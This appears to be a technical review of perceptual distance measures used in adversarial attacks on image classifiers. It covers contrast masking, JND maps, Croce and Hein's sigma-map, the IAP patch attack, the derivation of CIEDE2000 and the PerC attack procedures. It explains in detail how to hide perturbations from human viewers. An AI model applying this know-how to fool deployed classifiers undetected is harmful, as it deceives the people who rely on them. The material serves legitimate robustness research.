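Research on contrast masking supports Luo and colleagues' premise that people tolerate larger changes where the surroundings vary more, but not the rate at which tolerance rises in their formula. Legge and Foley measured how quickly tolerance rises in *Contrast masking in human vision* (1980), which Luo and colleagues cite without using its numbers.

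### How fast tolerance rises

Legge and Foley's observers looked for a faint grating, a pattern of bars whose brightness varies smoothly between light and dark. The grating had a spatial frequency of 2 cycles per degree, and a second grating, the mask, lay on top of it. A grating's contrast is how far its brightness departs from the average, so at 10% contrast the brightness ranges from 90% to 110% of the average. The mask had one of 11 contrasts, from 0.05% to 51.2%, and one of seven spatial frequencies, from 1 to 4 cycles per degree.

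Each trial showed the mask twice, for a fifth of a second each time. Only one exposure also contained the faint grating, and the observer had to say which. Three correct answers in a row made the grating fainter and one wrong answer made it stronger, so its contrast settled at the level where the observer was right about 79% of the time. All three observers were practised, and their results were similar.

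Without a mask, they detected the grating at a contrast of about 0.3%. Once the mask's contrast reached 3.2%, the threshold rose as a power of it:

$$C_t = [k(f)\, C]^{0.62}.$$

Here $C_t$ is the threshold, $C$ is the mask's contrast, and $k(f)$ is how strongly a mask of spatial frequency $f$ interferes. The exponent of 0.62 is an average over the seven mask frequencies, for which the exponents ranged from 0.525 to 0.711. When the mask had the same frequency as the faint grating, the exponent was 0.558.

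For any one grating, the standard deviation in a window is proportional to contrast, so perturbation sensitivity distance implies that tolerance rises with contrast to the power of 1. The checkerboard has roughly 32 times the variation of the smooth patch, which would raise tolerance only 8-fold if the exponent were 0.6. The formula gives the same distance for moving the smooth patch's centre by 2.4 levels and the checkerboard's by 76, but an exponent of 0.6 would put the second figure at about 19.

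The next table compares thresholds for a mask at 2 cycles per degree with a proportional rule that agrees with them at a mask contrast of 3.2%. The values for the two stronger masks come from the fitted equation.

| Mask contrast | Threshold in Legge and Foley | Threshold under a proportional rule |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | about 0.3% | 0 |
| 0.4% | about 0.12% | 0.11% |
| 3.2% | about 0.9% | 0.9% |
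| 51.2% | about 4.9% | 14% |

The second row shows a dip in the threshold, where a very faint mask made the grating about two and a half times easier to detect than no mask. The proportional rule is nearly right there only because its predictions happen to cross the dip. As the mask gets fainter still, the predicted threshold falls towards zero, while the actual threshold rises back to 0.3%.

Legge and Foley explain the dip and the slow rise with a single response curve. They assume that a detector in the visual system responds to an input $r$ with strength

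$$F(r) = \frac{a_1 |r|^{2.4}}{|r|^2 + a_2^2},$$

and that random noise is added to this response. To be detected reliably, the faint grating must therefore raise the response by a certain amount. At low contrast the response grows as the 2.4 power of the input, so the curve gets steeper, and a faint mask lifts the grating onto the steeper part. At high contrast the response grows only as the 0.4 power. The slope of the curve then falls in proportion to $C^{-0.6}$, which means that the extra contrast needed for a fixed increase in response rises in proportion to $C^{0.6}$.

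Other experiments also gave exponents below 1. Legge (1981), in *A power law for contrast discrimination*, lists 0.47 and 0.69 from one earlier study, about 0.5 from another, and a maximum of 0.70 from his own earlier measurements. But Legge and Foley note that some researchers had found thresholds rising in direct proportion to contrast, a pattern known as Weber's law, so the exponent evidently depends on the conditions. These experiments used smooth gratings and measured the light from the screen, whereas an attack alters single pixels and works with stored values, which aren't proportional to light. An exponent of 0.6 is therefore only a rough guide for photographs, but it is based on measurements, unlike the exponent of 1 in Luo and colleagues' formula.

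In a completely flat area, the formula assigns an infinite distance to any change. This is nearly right for a large grating, which becomes visible at a contrast of 0.3%, less than one level on mid-grey in an ordinary image file. But small patterns are harder to see. Legge and Foley's grating was 6 degrees wide, and when they narrowed it to 0.75 degrees, the threshold rose to about 0.5%. A single pixel is much smaller than that, so an attacker could probably change some isolated pixels in a blank wall by a few levels without anyone noticing.

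### Edges and texture

A standard deviation depends on the values in the window, but not on their arrangement. A 3 × 3 window beside the sharp edge of a door frame might have columns with the values 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8. Its standard deviation is 0.283, close to the checkerboard's 0.298, so the formula allows almost the same change in both. Moving all five of the checkerboard's bright pixels to one side of the window would form a ragged edge with the same standard deviation.

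Edges hide changes less well than texture does, as Liu, Lin and colleagues state in a 2010 conference paper, *Enhanced Just Noticeable Difference (JND) estimation with image decomposition*. In *Just noticeable difference for images with decomposition model*, from the same year, they argue that a model of visibility has to separate edges from texture, because disorder in the surroundings itself masks changes. A straight edge is orderly, and a viewer can tell what it should look like. Liu, Lin and colleagues split the picture into a cartoon-like image, with smooth regions and sharp edges, and a second image that holds the texture, then estimate masking separately in each.

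Luo and colleagues cite the first of these papers in support of contrast masking, but their formula ignores the distinction between edges and texture that the paper was written to make. This matters especially for their handwritten digits, which have almost no texture and which the attack alters mostly at the edges of pen strokes.

The paper that introduced SSAH, a later attack that confines its changes to fine detail, makes the opposite claim, that changes at the edges of objects are hard to see. Both claims can be true, depending on what the edge is compared with. An edge hides a change better than open sky does, but less well than foliage with the same standard deviation. The second comparison counts against Luo and colleagues' formula, which gives the edge and the foliage the same weight. The kind of change probably matters too. An edge that is made slightly stronger along its whole length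 still looks like an edge, but a single altered pixel can leave a notch in a straight line.

### Brightness, scale and orientation

Adding the same amount to all nine pixels in a window leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so the formula allows the same change in a dark area as in a bright one. In human vision, the smallest visible change varies with the brightness of the background.

Masking also depends on spatial frequency. The faint grating has a frequency of 2 cycles per degree. By Legge and Foley's equation, its threshold is about a third as high with a mask at 1 cycle per degree as with an equally strong mask at 2 cycles per degree. With an equally strong mask at 4 cycles per degree, the threshold is about half as high as with the mask at 2. All three masks have about the same standard deviation if the window is large enough to hold several whole cycles.

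A 3 × 3 window is far too small for that. A screen with 96 pixels per inch, viewed from 60 cm, shows about 40 pixels per degree, so one cycle of Legge and Foley's faint grating would cover 20 pixels. The window covers less than a sixth of a cycle, so its standard deviation mainly reflects how steeply the brightness changes at that point. Halfway between a bright bar and a dark one, the standard deviation is about 11 times as high as at the centre of either bar, so the formula allows a change 11 times as large there, although both pixels belong to the same pattern.

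Standard deviation also doesn't capture orientation, since rotating a striped patch by 90 degrees doesn't change it. Watson and Solomon (1997), in *Model of visual contrast gain control and pattern masking*, used separate channels for different orientations and spatial frequencies, with activity in other channels reducing each channel's response. They fitted the model to measurements of how well people detect one pattern on top of another. *ColorVideoVDP* (2024), a program that predicts visible differences between two versions of an image or video, also accounts for the eye's lower sensitivity to fine patterns and for masking in textured areas.

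To use spatial frequency, a model has to convert pixels into degrees of visual angle, which requires a viewing distance. An attacker usually doesn't know how far away the viewer will be, and a suspicious viewer can zoom in. The local standard deviation is convenient because it doesn't require a viewing distance, but this also means that the formula gives the same answer at every distance.

### Maps of just noticeable differences

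Developers of image watermarks face a problem much like the attacker's, because they hide messages in pictures that software should be able to read but people should not notice. Some use a just-noticeable-difference map, which estimates how far each pixel can change before a viewer would see the change. *Watermark Anything with Localized Messages* (2024) describes one in full, adapted from Chou and Li's 1995 model.

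The first part of the map handles brightness. It takes a weighted average $B$ of the 24 pixels around each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255, and calculates a tolerance:

$$LA = \begin{cases} 17\left(1 - \sqrt{B/127}\right) + 3, & B \le 127 \\ \frac{3}{128}(B - 127) + 3, & B > 127. \end{cases}$$

In a flat area, this gives about 20 levels on black, 3 on mid-grey and 6 on white. The second part handles masking. It measures the gradient strength $C$, meaning how much brightness differs between opposite sides of a 3 × 3 window, and calculates

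$$CM = \frac{16\, C^{2.4}}{C^2 + 26^2}.$$

The map then combines the two as $H = LA + CM - \gamma \min(LA, CM)$, where the last term allows for overlap between the effects. The map doubles the result for blue because people are less sensitive to shifts in blue than in red or green.

This map avoids two faults of perturbation sensitivity distance: it never divides by zero, and its tolerance depends on background brightness. Its masking term also grows much more slowly than the gradient, rising as the 0.4 power at high gradients. Legge and Foley measured an exponent of about 0.6. The exponents differ because the masking term has the same form as their response curve, whereas they derived thresholds from the slope of that curve.

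The map handles edges even worse. For the window with columns of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, the gradient is 612 and the printed formula gives a tolerance of more than 200 levels. That can't be the smallest visible change, so the masking values make sense only as a relative guide to where changes should go. In the checkerboard, opposite sides of the window are identical, so the gradient at the centre is zero and the pixel gets the same tolerance as one on flat grey, about 3 levels.

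Other maps protect edges explicitly. According to *Survey on JND* (Wu and colleagues, 2019), Yang and colleagues added an edge detector to Chou and Li's approach, and Liu, Lin and colleagues later separated edges from texture. *Perception Improvement for Free* (2020) used a map with an edge detector, along with a term for background brightness, in an adversarial attack.

Wu and colleagues also illustrate how much the placement of noise matters. They add noise to two copies of a picture, spreading it evenly in one and following a just-noticeable-difference map in the other. The typical change is about 12 levels in both, but the copies clearly differ in quality.

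Recent watermarking work supports the same conclusion. *Mask Image Watermarking* (2025) compares several ways of improving a watermark's appearance while keeping pixel error and structural similarity comparable. Adjusting the watermark with a just-noticeable-difference map removed many visible flaws without making the message harder to recover. In *CASIAL* (2026), adding such a map left the typical change at about 2.3 levels but moved it out of smooth backgrounds. The score on LPIPS, which uses a neural network to measure how much images differ, fell from 0.0202 to 0.0074. LPIPS only models human judgement, so this result is weaker evidence than a test with viewers.

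Avoiding smooth areas is difficult in pictures that contain little else. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) describes a watermark whose changes fall mostly where the eye is not sensitive. Its message can't be recovered from a crop of blue sky, and very uniform pictures are hard to watermark. An attacker who avoids smooth areas has the same difficulty with a picture of an aeroplane against a clear sky.

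### Croce and Hein's limit on each pixel

The cap that Croce and Hein put on each pixel depends on their σ-map, the square root of the smaller of the deviations along the pixel's row ($x$) and column ($y$):

$$\sigma_{ij} = \sqrt{\min\{\sigma_{ij}^{(x)},\, \sigma_{ij}^{(y)}\}}.$$

In a greyscale image, a pixel's value may change by at most $\kappa\sigma_i$ in either direction, where $\kappa$ is a constant. In a colour image, the limit is $\kappa\sigma_{ij}x_{ij}$, so it also shrinks as the pixel gets darker.

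The table applies the greyscale limit with $\kappa = 0.8$, the value Croce and Hein used for handwritten digits. The diagonal edge has three pixels at 0.2 in one corner and six at 0.8. The two columns of results use different scales, so the useful comparison is between rows.

| Surroundings of the pixel | Change that adds 1 to Luo and colleagues' distance | Largest change that Croce and Hein allow |
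|---|---|---|
| Smooth patch, centre 0.03 brighter | 2.4 levels | 24 levels |
| Checkerboard | 76 levels | 108 levels |
| Vertical edge | 72 levels | none |
| Diagonal edge | 72 levels | 108 levels |

The vertical edge is now protected from changes, because nothing varies along its column. The diagonal edge varies in both directions, so the σ-map treats it exactly like the checkerboard. The rule also prevents the attacker from changing perfectly straight vertical stripes, such as those on a shirt, even if the stripes would hide the change.

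The square root brings the rule closer to the results of the masking experiments. Variation along the row is 20 times as high in the checkerboard as in the smooth patch, but the allowed change is only 4.5 times as high, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.5, near the measured values. Croce and Hein chose the square root for a different reason, to give the attack more room where variation is low. The 24 levels allowed in the smooth patch look too large, because the centre of that patch differs from its neighbours by only about 8 levels.

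For colour images, the limit on how much a pixel can change is proportional to its value, so a black pixel can't change at all. The map in *Watermark Anything*, however, gives black areas the highest tolerance of any flat background.

Croce and Hein support their claim about visibility with example pictures. In one, an attack with no limit on colour changes 0.04% of the pixels, about 20, and they are easy to spot. A second attack, which has the same colour limit at every pixel, changes 2.7% of the pixels, and its changes are also visible. The σ-map version also changes 2.7%, but Croce and Hein judge the result imperceptible. The last comparison is informative because both attacks change the same share of pixels, but it rests on selected examples and their own visual judgement.

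The limits make the attack much weaker. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network classified 2.2% of images correctly when the attack could give 10 pixels any colour. When the σ-map version could change 100 pixels, the network still classified 52.4% correctly.

### IAP's penalty for small patches

Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, apply the idea to adversarial patches, where the attacker alters only one small region but can change it as much as necessary. They define sensitivity as

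$$Sens = \frac{1}{\sigma + \lambda},$$

where $\sigma$ is again the square root of the smaller of the horizontal and vertical deviations, averaged across the colour channels. The small constant $\lambda$ prevents division by zero. For a patch of height $h$ and width $w$, the distance is

$$D(x, \hat{x}) = \frac{1}{h \times w} \sum_{k,l} Sens(x; k, l) \cdot |x_{kl} - \hat{x}_{kl}|.$$

Unlike the original formula, this version takes absolute changes and divides by the size of the patch. Dutta and Zhang credit the distance to Luo and colleagues, but the square root changes its weights considerably. With a negligible $\lambda$, a change in the smooth patch adds 4.5 times as much to the distance as the same change in the checkerboard, compared with about 31 times in the original.

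The attack uses sensitivity three times. First, it searches for a place where the network is vulnerable and the surroundings vary. It then adds $D$, multiplied by a weight, to the quantity it minimises, so a visible change is allowed if it helps the attack enough. Finally, it takes smaller steps at sensitive pixels and averages the gradient across the colour channels to keep each pixel's basic colour. Because $D$ is a penalty, the attacker has to choose its weight instead of a maximum distance. A higher weight makes the patch harder to see and the attack slightly less successful.

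Dutta and Zhang tested patches of 84 × 84 pixels, which cover 14% of a picture. They compared IAP with four other patch attacks, of which masked PGD had the best LPIPS scores. Masked PGD is a standard gradient attack confined to the patch, and it could change each pixel value by up to 16 levels. On ImageNet photographs, with ResNet-50 as the target, IAP's patches scored 0.12 on LPIPS and masked PGD's scored 0.24. Both attacks succeeded on more than 97% of images.

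Twenty-eight participants with a background in machine learning each saw 20 pairs of pictures, each with one clean and one altered picture. They could choose the left or right picture as the altered one, or answer that both looked clean or both looked altered. They correctly identified 4.2% of the IAP images and 94.5% of the masked PGD images. This is much better evidence than a few example pictures, and the gap is too large to be an accident of who took part.

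However, the test does not show that IAP's changes are below the threshold of detection. Participants who were unsure could answer that both pictures looked clean, whereas Legge and Foley's observers had to choose. If forced to choose, some unsure participants might have picked the altered picture more often than chance. The study also compares whole attacks, so it can't show how much of the improvement comes from the distance and how much from the patch's position or the rule about colour.

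Dutta and Zhang acknowledge that their updates ignore a pixel's immediate neighbours. They calculate sensitivity from the original picture and don't check whether the new value fits the values around it, so a pixel can still end up unnaturally bright or dark.

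## How perceptual colour distance is calculated from RGB values

Perceptual colour distance, which Zhao and colleagues propose, estimates how different a pixel's colour looks before and after the change. The estimate does not depend on neighbouring pixels. The attack still changes the red, green and blue values in the image file, because the classifier takes those as input, but it measures the change perceptually.

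Zhao and colleagues' green square, with the stored values (15, 240, 15), makes a good worked example. The noise they added moved one channel by up to 15 levels. Lowering green from 240 to 225 or raising blue from 15 to 30 would each be a change of 15 levels, so the two changes have the same size under every Lp norm. Zhao and colleagues give no colour differences for the square, but anyone can calculate them from the standard formulas.

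### From stored values to light

The values in an image file are not proportional to light. A screen applies a gamma curve, which turns the stored values into light and makes steps near the dark end much smaller than steps near the bright end. The calculation has to apply the same curve before it can say anything about what reaches the eye. For sRGB, the usual standard for image files, a stored value $V$ becomes $v = V/255$ and then

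$$\ell = \begin{cases} \left(\dfrac{v + 0.055}{1.055}\right)^{2.4}, & v > 0.04045 \\ v/12.92, & v \le 0.04045. \end{cases}$$

Here $\ell$ is the amount of light as a share of the channel's maximum. Lowering green from 240 to 225 reduces its light from 87.1% of the maximum to 75.3%, a loss of 11.8 percentage points. Raising blue from 15 to 30 increases its light from 0.5% to 1.3%, a gain of 0.8 points. Both stored values change by 15, but the change in light is 14 times as large for green.

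Image datasets rarely record how a picture was made, so Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020) assume sRGB and a standard daylight white called D65 in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*. The conversion printed in *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* (Bassett, Graves and Reilly, 2020) omits the gamma curve, but two of the three colour distances the paper gives for changes to a blue square match a calculation that includes it.

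The next step converts the three amounts of light to XYZ, a description of colour that the International Commission on Illumination (CIE) based on how the eye responds to different wavelengths:

$$\begin{pmatrix} X \\ Y \\ Z \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4125 & 0.3576 & 0.1804 \\ 0.2127 & 0.7152 & 0.0722 \\ 0.0193 & 0.1192 & 0.9503 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} R \\ G \\ B \end{pmatrix}.$$

$Y$ is luminance, the physical counterpart of brightness. The middle row shows that green light contributes about ten times as much to luminance as the same share of blue light. Lowering green reduces the square's luminance from 0.6245 to 0.5398, while raising blue increases it only to 0.6251. The change to green now alters luminance more than 140 times as much as the change to blue.

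### From light to lightness, chroma and hue

Equal distances in XYZ do not look equal either, which is why, as CIE's *Colorimetry-Part 6* (2014) explains, the CIE standardised more nearly uniform spaces. CIELAB, from 1976, is one of them. It divides $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ by the values for white (0.9505, 1 and 1.0888 under D65), compresses each result with a function that is mostly a cube root, and takes differences:

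$$L^* = 116 f(Y/Y_n) - 16$$
$$a^* = 500\left[f(X/X_n) - f(Y/Y_n)\right]$$
$$b^* = 200\left[f(Y/Y_n) - f(Z/Z_n)\right]$$

$$f(t) = \begin{cases} \sqrt[3]{t}, & t > (6/29)^3 \\ \dfrac{t}{3(6/29)^2} + \dfrac{4}{29}, & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

$L^*$ is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white. The $a^*$ axis runs from green to red and the $b^*$ axis from blue to yellow, with greys at zero on both. The formulas use a cube root because a given amount of extra light is easier to see when there is little light already.

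CIELCH describes the same space in polar form. Chroma, $C = \sqrt{a^{*2} + b^{*2}}$, is the distance from grey and measures how vivid the colour is. Hue, $h$, is the angle around the grey axis.

| | Original | Green lowered by 15 | Blue raised by 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored values | 15, 240, 15 | 15, 225, 15 | 15, 240, 30 |
| Light | 0.0048, 0.8714, 0.0048 | 0.0048, 0.7529, 0.0048 | 0.0048, 0.8714, 0.0130 |
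| X, Y, Z | 0.3144, 0.6245, 0.1085 | 0.2721, 0.5398, 0.0944 | 0.3159, 0.6251, 0.1163 |
| L\*, a\*, b\* | 83.15, −81.59, 78.23 | 78.45, −77.60, 74.34 | 83.18, −81.18, 76.12 |
| Chroma and hue | 113.04, 136.20° | 107.46, 136.23° | 111.28, 136.84° |

The plain CIELAB distance is the straight line between two points in this space:

$$\Delta E^*_{ab} = \sqrt{(\Delta L^*)^2 + (\Delta a^*)^2 + (\Delta b^*)^2}.$$

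It is 7.29 for the change to green and 2.16 for the change to blue. The ratio between them has fallen to 3.4 because the square contains so little blue light that a small addition raises $Z$ by 7%, and the cube root magnifies changes at low values.

### The corrections in CIEDE2000

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022) recount in *Measuring Perceptual Color Differences of Smartphone Photographs* that experiments in the 1980s showed CIELAB to be less perceptually uniform than its designers intended. The CIE published a corrected formula in 1994 and a more elaborate one, CIEDE2000, in 2001. Colour scientists fitted CIEDE2000's constants to four sets of human judgements about pairs of plain colour patches, rather than deriving them from a theory of the eye.

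Sharma, Wu and Dalal (2005), in *The CIEDE2000 Color-Difference Formula*, set out the calculation step by step. It starts by stretching the $a^*$ axis for colours near grey, by up to half, and recalculating chroma and hue. The marks in $C'$ and $h'$ show that the stretch has been applied. For the green square it changes nothing that matters. The differences in lightness and chroma are simple subtractions, and the hue angle becomes a length:

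$$\Delta H' = 2\sqrt{C'_1 C'_2}\,\sin(\Delta h'/2).$$

The formula then combines the three differences:

$$\Delta E_{00} = \sqrt{\left(\frac{\Delta L'}{S_L}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\Delta C'}{S_C}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\Delta H'}{S_H}\right)^2 + R_T\,\frac{\Delta C'}{S_C}\,\frac{\Delta H'}{S_H}}.$$

There are also three constants, $k_L$, $k_C$ and $k_H$, for unusual viewing conditions, but Zhao and colleagues set them to 1. The remaining quantities depend on the averages of the two colours, marked with a bar:

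$$S_L = 1 + \frac{0.015(\bar{L} - 50)^2}{\sqrt{20 + (\bar{L} - 50)^2}}, \qquad S_C = 1 + 0.045\,\bar{C}', \qquad S_H = 1 + 0.015\,\bar{C}'\,T$$

$$T = 1 - 0.17\cos(\bar{h}' - 30°) + 0.24\cos 2\bar{h}' + 0.32\cos(3\bar{h}' + 6°) - 0.20\cos(4\bar{h}' - 63°)$$

$$R_T = -2\sqrt{\frac{\bar{C}'^7}{\bar{C}'^7 + 25^7}}\;\sin\left(60°\exp\left[-\left(\frac{\bar{h}' - 275°}{25°}\right)^2\right]\right)$$

**$S_L$** reduces the weight of lightness differences between very dark or very light colours. It is 1 at a lightness of 50 and rises to about 1.75 at black and white.

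**$S_C$** reduces the weight of chroma differences between vivid colours, because people notice a slight tint in a grey more easily than an equal shift in a strong green. It is 1 for grey and about 6 for the green square.

**$S_H$** does the same for hue differences, but less strongly and by an amount that depends on the hue. $T$ is about 1.35 for the green square and about 0.7 for some saturated blues, so a hue shift counts for less in that green than in an equally vivid blue.

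**$R_T$** matters only for blues, near a hue angle of 275°, where changes in chroma and hue partly cancel or reinforce each other. One pair of vivid blues in Sharma and colleagues' test table has a $\Delta E_{00}$ of 1.00. Without this term it would be 0.78. With the term, but with chroma changing in the opposite direction, it would be about 0.47.

### Which step separates green from blue

For the green square $R_T$ is practically zero, which leaves three differences and their divisors.

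| | Green lowered by 15 | Blue raised by 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Lightness difference ÷ $S_L$ | −4.70 ÷ 1.46 = −3.23 | 0.03 ÷ 1.49 = 0.02 |
| Chroma difference ÷ $S_C$ | −5.57 ÷ 5.96 = −0.94 | −1.75 ÷ 6.05 = −0.29 |
| Hue difference ÷ $S_H$ | 0.05 ÷ 3.23 = 0.02 | 1.26 ÷ 3.27 = 0.38 |
| Plain CIELAB distance | 7.29 | 2.16 |
| $\Delta E_{00}$ | 3.36 | 0.48 |

The change to green scores higher mainly because it darkens the square. Lightness accounts for 92% of its squared $\Delta E_{00}$, and without the lightness difference the result would have been about 0.94. The darkening comes from two early steps in the calculation, the gamma curve and the luminance weights. The change to blue barely affects lightness, so the large divisors for chroma and hue apply to nearly all of it. They reduce its distance from 2.16 to 0.48 and raise the ratio of the green distance to the blue distance from 3.4 to 7.

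Changes to the blue channel are not always hard to see. On a mid-grey square with all three values at 128, lowering green by 15 gives a $\Delta E_{00}$ of 11.6, and raising blue by 15 gives 7.7. The blue step adds about seven times as much light when blue starts at 128 as when it starts at 15, and grey has no chroma, so $S_C$ stays close to 1. Zhao and colleagues therefore claim an advantage in smooth areas only where the colour is saturated.

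The example also shows the advantage of CIEDE2000 over plain CIELAB distance. They say only that the plain distance is further from what people perceive. They don't run their attacks with both measures, but they couldn't see the blue noise in their demonstration, and the CIEDE2000 distance of 0.48 fits that better than the CIELAB distance of 2.16.

Similarly, in Sharma and colleagues' test table, a pair of near-greys 0.89 apart in CIELAB and a pair of vivid blues 2.92 apart both have a $\Delta E_{00}$ of 1.00. An attack that limited plain CIELAB distance would treat the difference between the blues as more than three times as large as that between the near-greys.

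### How to read a value of ΔE00

Rony and colleagues give the usual guide. A distance below 1 is imperceptible, one from 1 to 2 is visible on close inspection, and one from 2 to 10 is visible at a glance. Above 10, the two colours are clearly different. By this guide, the change to green is obvious and the change to blue is invisible.

No experiment is cited for these bands. The lowest boundary comes from a convention. According to the encyclopaedia article *Color difference*, the designers of all the CIE's formulas of this kind intended a difference of 1.0 to equal one just noticeable difference, but later experiments may undermine that assumption. The bands are also given without a detection rate or viewing conditions, so 1.0 is only a rule of thumb.

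The current standard for the formula, in BSI's edition, also limits its scope to the colours of objects that reflect or transmit light, and to displays only when they simulate such objects. A photograph on a screen arguably qualifies. It is a separate question whether a formula fitted to plain patches is a suitable model of how people see single pixels in a photograph.

### From pixels to an image

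Each pixel now has its own $\Delta E_{00}$. To get one number for the whole image, Zhao and colleagues take the L2 norm of these values:

$$C_2(x, x') = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Delta E_{00}(x_i, x'_i)^2\right)^{1/2}.$$

In a demonstration square of 20 × 20 pixels, lowering green by 15 in every pixel gives a perceptual colour distance ($C_2$) of about 67, while raising blue by 15 gives about 10. The ordinary L2 norm is 300 levels in both cases.

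The sum runs over pixels after the three channels have been combined, so the definition avoids the ambiguity about colour in Luo and colleagues' definition. $C_2$ is an L2 norm, so unlike perturbation sensitivity distance, it penalises one large colour difference more than the same total difference spread over several pixels.

$C_2$ still depends on image size, though it grows with the square root of the number of pixels instead of in proportion to it. In the 299 × 299 photographs that Zhao and colleagues attack, a difference of 1 at every pixel gives a $C_2$ of 299. So does a difference of 10 at 894 pixels and none elsewhere, which by the usual guide would be obvious if those pixels formed a solid patch. Dividing $C_2$ by 299 gives a typical difference per pixel, but neither number depends on where the changes are.

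One of the paper's two printed attack procedures defines $C_2$ with a minus sign and then keeps the successful image with the smallest $C_2$. Taken literally, this would select the image with the most visible changes. The paper reports positive values, so the procedure is evidently meant to select the image with the smallest distance.

### Passing gradients back to RGB

To reduce $C_2$, an attack needs to know how it responds to each stored value. Every step from RGB to $\Delta E_{00}$ is a formula with a derivative almost everywhere, so the chain rule applies. For one pixel $x'_i$ of the altered image,

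$$\frac{\partial C_2}{\partial x'_i} = \frac{\Delta E_i}{C_2} \cdot \frac{\partial \Delta E_i}{\partial (L^*, a^*, b^*)} \cdot \frac{\partial (L^*, a^*, b^*)}{\partial (X, Y, Z)} \cdot M \cdot \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x'_i},$$

where $\Delta E_i$ is the pixel's $\Delta E_{00}$ and $M$ is the matrix that converts light to XYZ. Zhao and colleagues wrote the conversion in PyTorch, a programming library that works out such products automatically. Earlier work in computer vision had used CIEDE2000 to judge finished images, whereas they use it to steer the changes.

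The leading factor gives the strongest correction to the pixels with the largest colour differences. The other factors convert that correction into changes in red, green and blue. Over the 15 levels in the example, each level of green adds about 0.22 to $\Delta E_{00}$ on average and each level of blue about 0.03. An attack that minimises the colour difference will therefore undo changes to green much sooner than changes to blue, and larger RGB changes can remain where, according to the formula, they are hard to see. How the attack balances this against fooling the classifier depends on the optimisation method.

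Bassett and colleagues instead convert the image to CIELAB, add the perturbation there, and convert the result back to RGB for the classifier. This makes limiting each pixel's change as simple as it is for an Lp norm. They rejected CIEDE2000 because its divisors change with the pair of colours, so it is not an Lp distance in any colour space.

### Where the formula is not smooth

An attack usually starts from the unaltered image, where every colour difference is zero and the square root in the distance formula has no ordinary derivative. Pure greys are also a problem because they have no hue. A program must define values for both cases.

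Sharma and colleagues identify a less obvious fault in the average hue. If two colours lie almost exactly opposite each other around the grey axis, a tiny shift in one can change which way round the hue circle is shorter. The average hue then flips by 180°, $T$ changes with it, and $\Delta E_{00}$ jumps. In their test table, they compare a faintly reddish grey ($a^*$ = 2.49, $b^*$ = −0.0010) with a faintly greenish one ($a^*$ = −2.49). When the second colour's $b^*$ rises from 0.0010 to 0.0011, $\Delta E_{00}$ rises from 7.1792 to 7.2195.

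They also found two smaller breaks. The hue difference changes sign at the same place, which affects the $R_T$ term, and a negligible step occurs where the hue angle passes from 360° back to 0°.

Two close colours can have opposite hues only if both are nearly grey, so the jumps in CIEDE2000 distance stay small in ordinary use. The largest jump is under 0.2734 for colours within 5 CIELAB units of each other, and under 0.0119 for colours within 1 unit. The jumps grow sharply for colours further apart, as Sharma, Wu and colleagues (2004) report in *Mathematical Discontinuities in CIEDE2000 Color Difference Computations*.

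Sharma and colleagues nevertheless conclude in their 2005 article that the jumps rule out gradient-based optimisation, which is what Zhao and colleagues use the formula for. That conclusion seems too strict for this purpose. A gradient method can step across a jump, but it can then recalculate the distance and keep the best image it has found. The risk of crossing a jump is greatest in grey walls, roads and overcast skies. An attacker could also follow a suggestion from Sharma and colleagues and use the hue of the reference colour instead of the average hue. This removes the main jump but makes the formula asymmetric, which hardly matters when one of the two images is always the original.

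Programming errors have done more demonstrable harm. Sharma and colleagues found several faulty versions of CIEDE2000 online, some from reputable sources, that passed all the formula's published worked examples. They released their test table to catch such faults. Rony and colleagues tested Zhao and colleagues' code against this table and found errors that produced wrong distances and gradients. They don't say how large the errors were, so the $C_2$ values that Zhao and colleagues published may be off by an unknown amount.

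## The two attacks that minimise perceptual colour distance

Zhao and colleagues built two attacks around perceptual colour distance. PerC-C&W is the C&W attack with $C_2$ in place of the L2 norm. PerC-AL is a new procedure that reaches smaller colour distances in far fewer iterations. Both look for the smallest $C_2$ at which the network gives a wrong answer, whereas Luo and colleagues fix a maximum distance and, within that limit, make the network favour the wrong answer by as large a margin as possible.

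### Replacing the norm in C&W

PerC-C&W minimises

$$C_2(x, x') + \lambda f(x').$$

Here $f$ is C&W's classification term, with the same confidence margin $\kappa$. If raising blue by 15 levels on the green square helps fool the network as much as lowering green by 15, PerC-C&W penalises the change to blue less, while C&W penalises both changes equally.

As in C&W, the attacker has to run the optimisation several times to find a good value for the weight $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is too low, the network still classifies the picture correctly, and if it is too high, the attack changes the colours more than it needs to. Zhao and colleagues write the budget as a product, so 3 × 100 means three values of $\lambda$ with 100 iterations each. Their largest budget is 9 × 1,000.

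The starting value matters too, because the search has only three attempts to correct a bad one. Zhao and colleagues chose it by grid search, trying several values and keeping the one that worked best. For targeted attacks, the best value was 10 for PerC-C&W and 1 for C&W. For untargeted attacks with the smaller budgets, PerC-C&W needed a starting value of 100. PerC-C&W's higher weights make sense because $C_2$ is a much larger number than the L2 norm, so the classification term needs more weight to balance it.

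The stated budgets exclude the grid search, which multiplied the number of iterations by five. With a stated budget of 9 × 1,000, an attacker who also has to find the starting value runs about 45,000 iterations.

### PerC-AL step by step

PerC-AL, short for "perceptual color distance alternating loss", has no weight to tune. Instead of adding its two goals together, it works on one at a time:

1. Check how the network classifies the current picture.
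2. If the attack hasn't succeeded yet, take a step on the classification loss. In a targeted attack this step makes the target class more likely, and in an untargeted attack it makes the correct class less likely.
3. If the attack has succeeded, take a step that reduces $C_2$ and ignore the network.
4. Clip any value outside the legal range and round every value to one of the 256 levels that an 8-bit image file can store.
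5. Repeat for a set number of iterations, then return the successful picture with the smallest $C_2$.

The picture therefore moves back and forth across the network's decision boundary, the line between pictures that it assigns to different classes. A colour step may carry the picture back to the correct side, and the next classification step pushes it across again, ideally at a point where the colours have changed less.

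The colour steps shrink as the attack proceeds, from an L2 norm of 0.5 to 0.05 in targeted attacks, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The finished perturbations have an average L2 norm of just over 1, so an early colour step can undo a large part of the perturbation, while later steps make finer adjustments. For untargeted attacks, which need smaller perturbations, the first colour step is 0.1.

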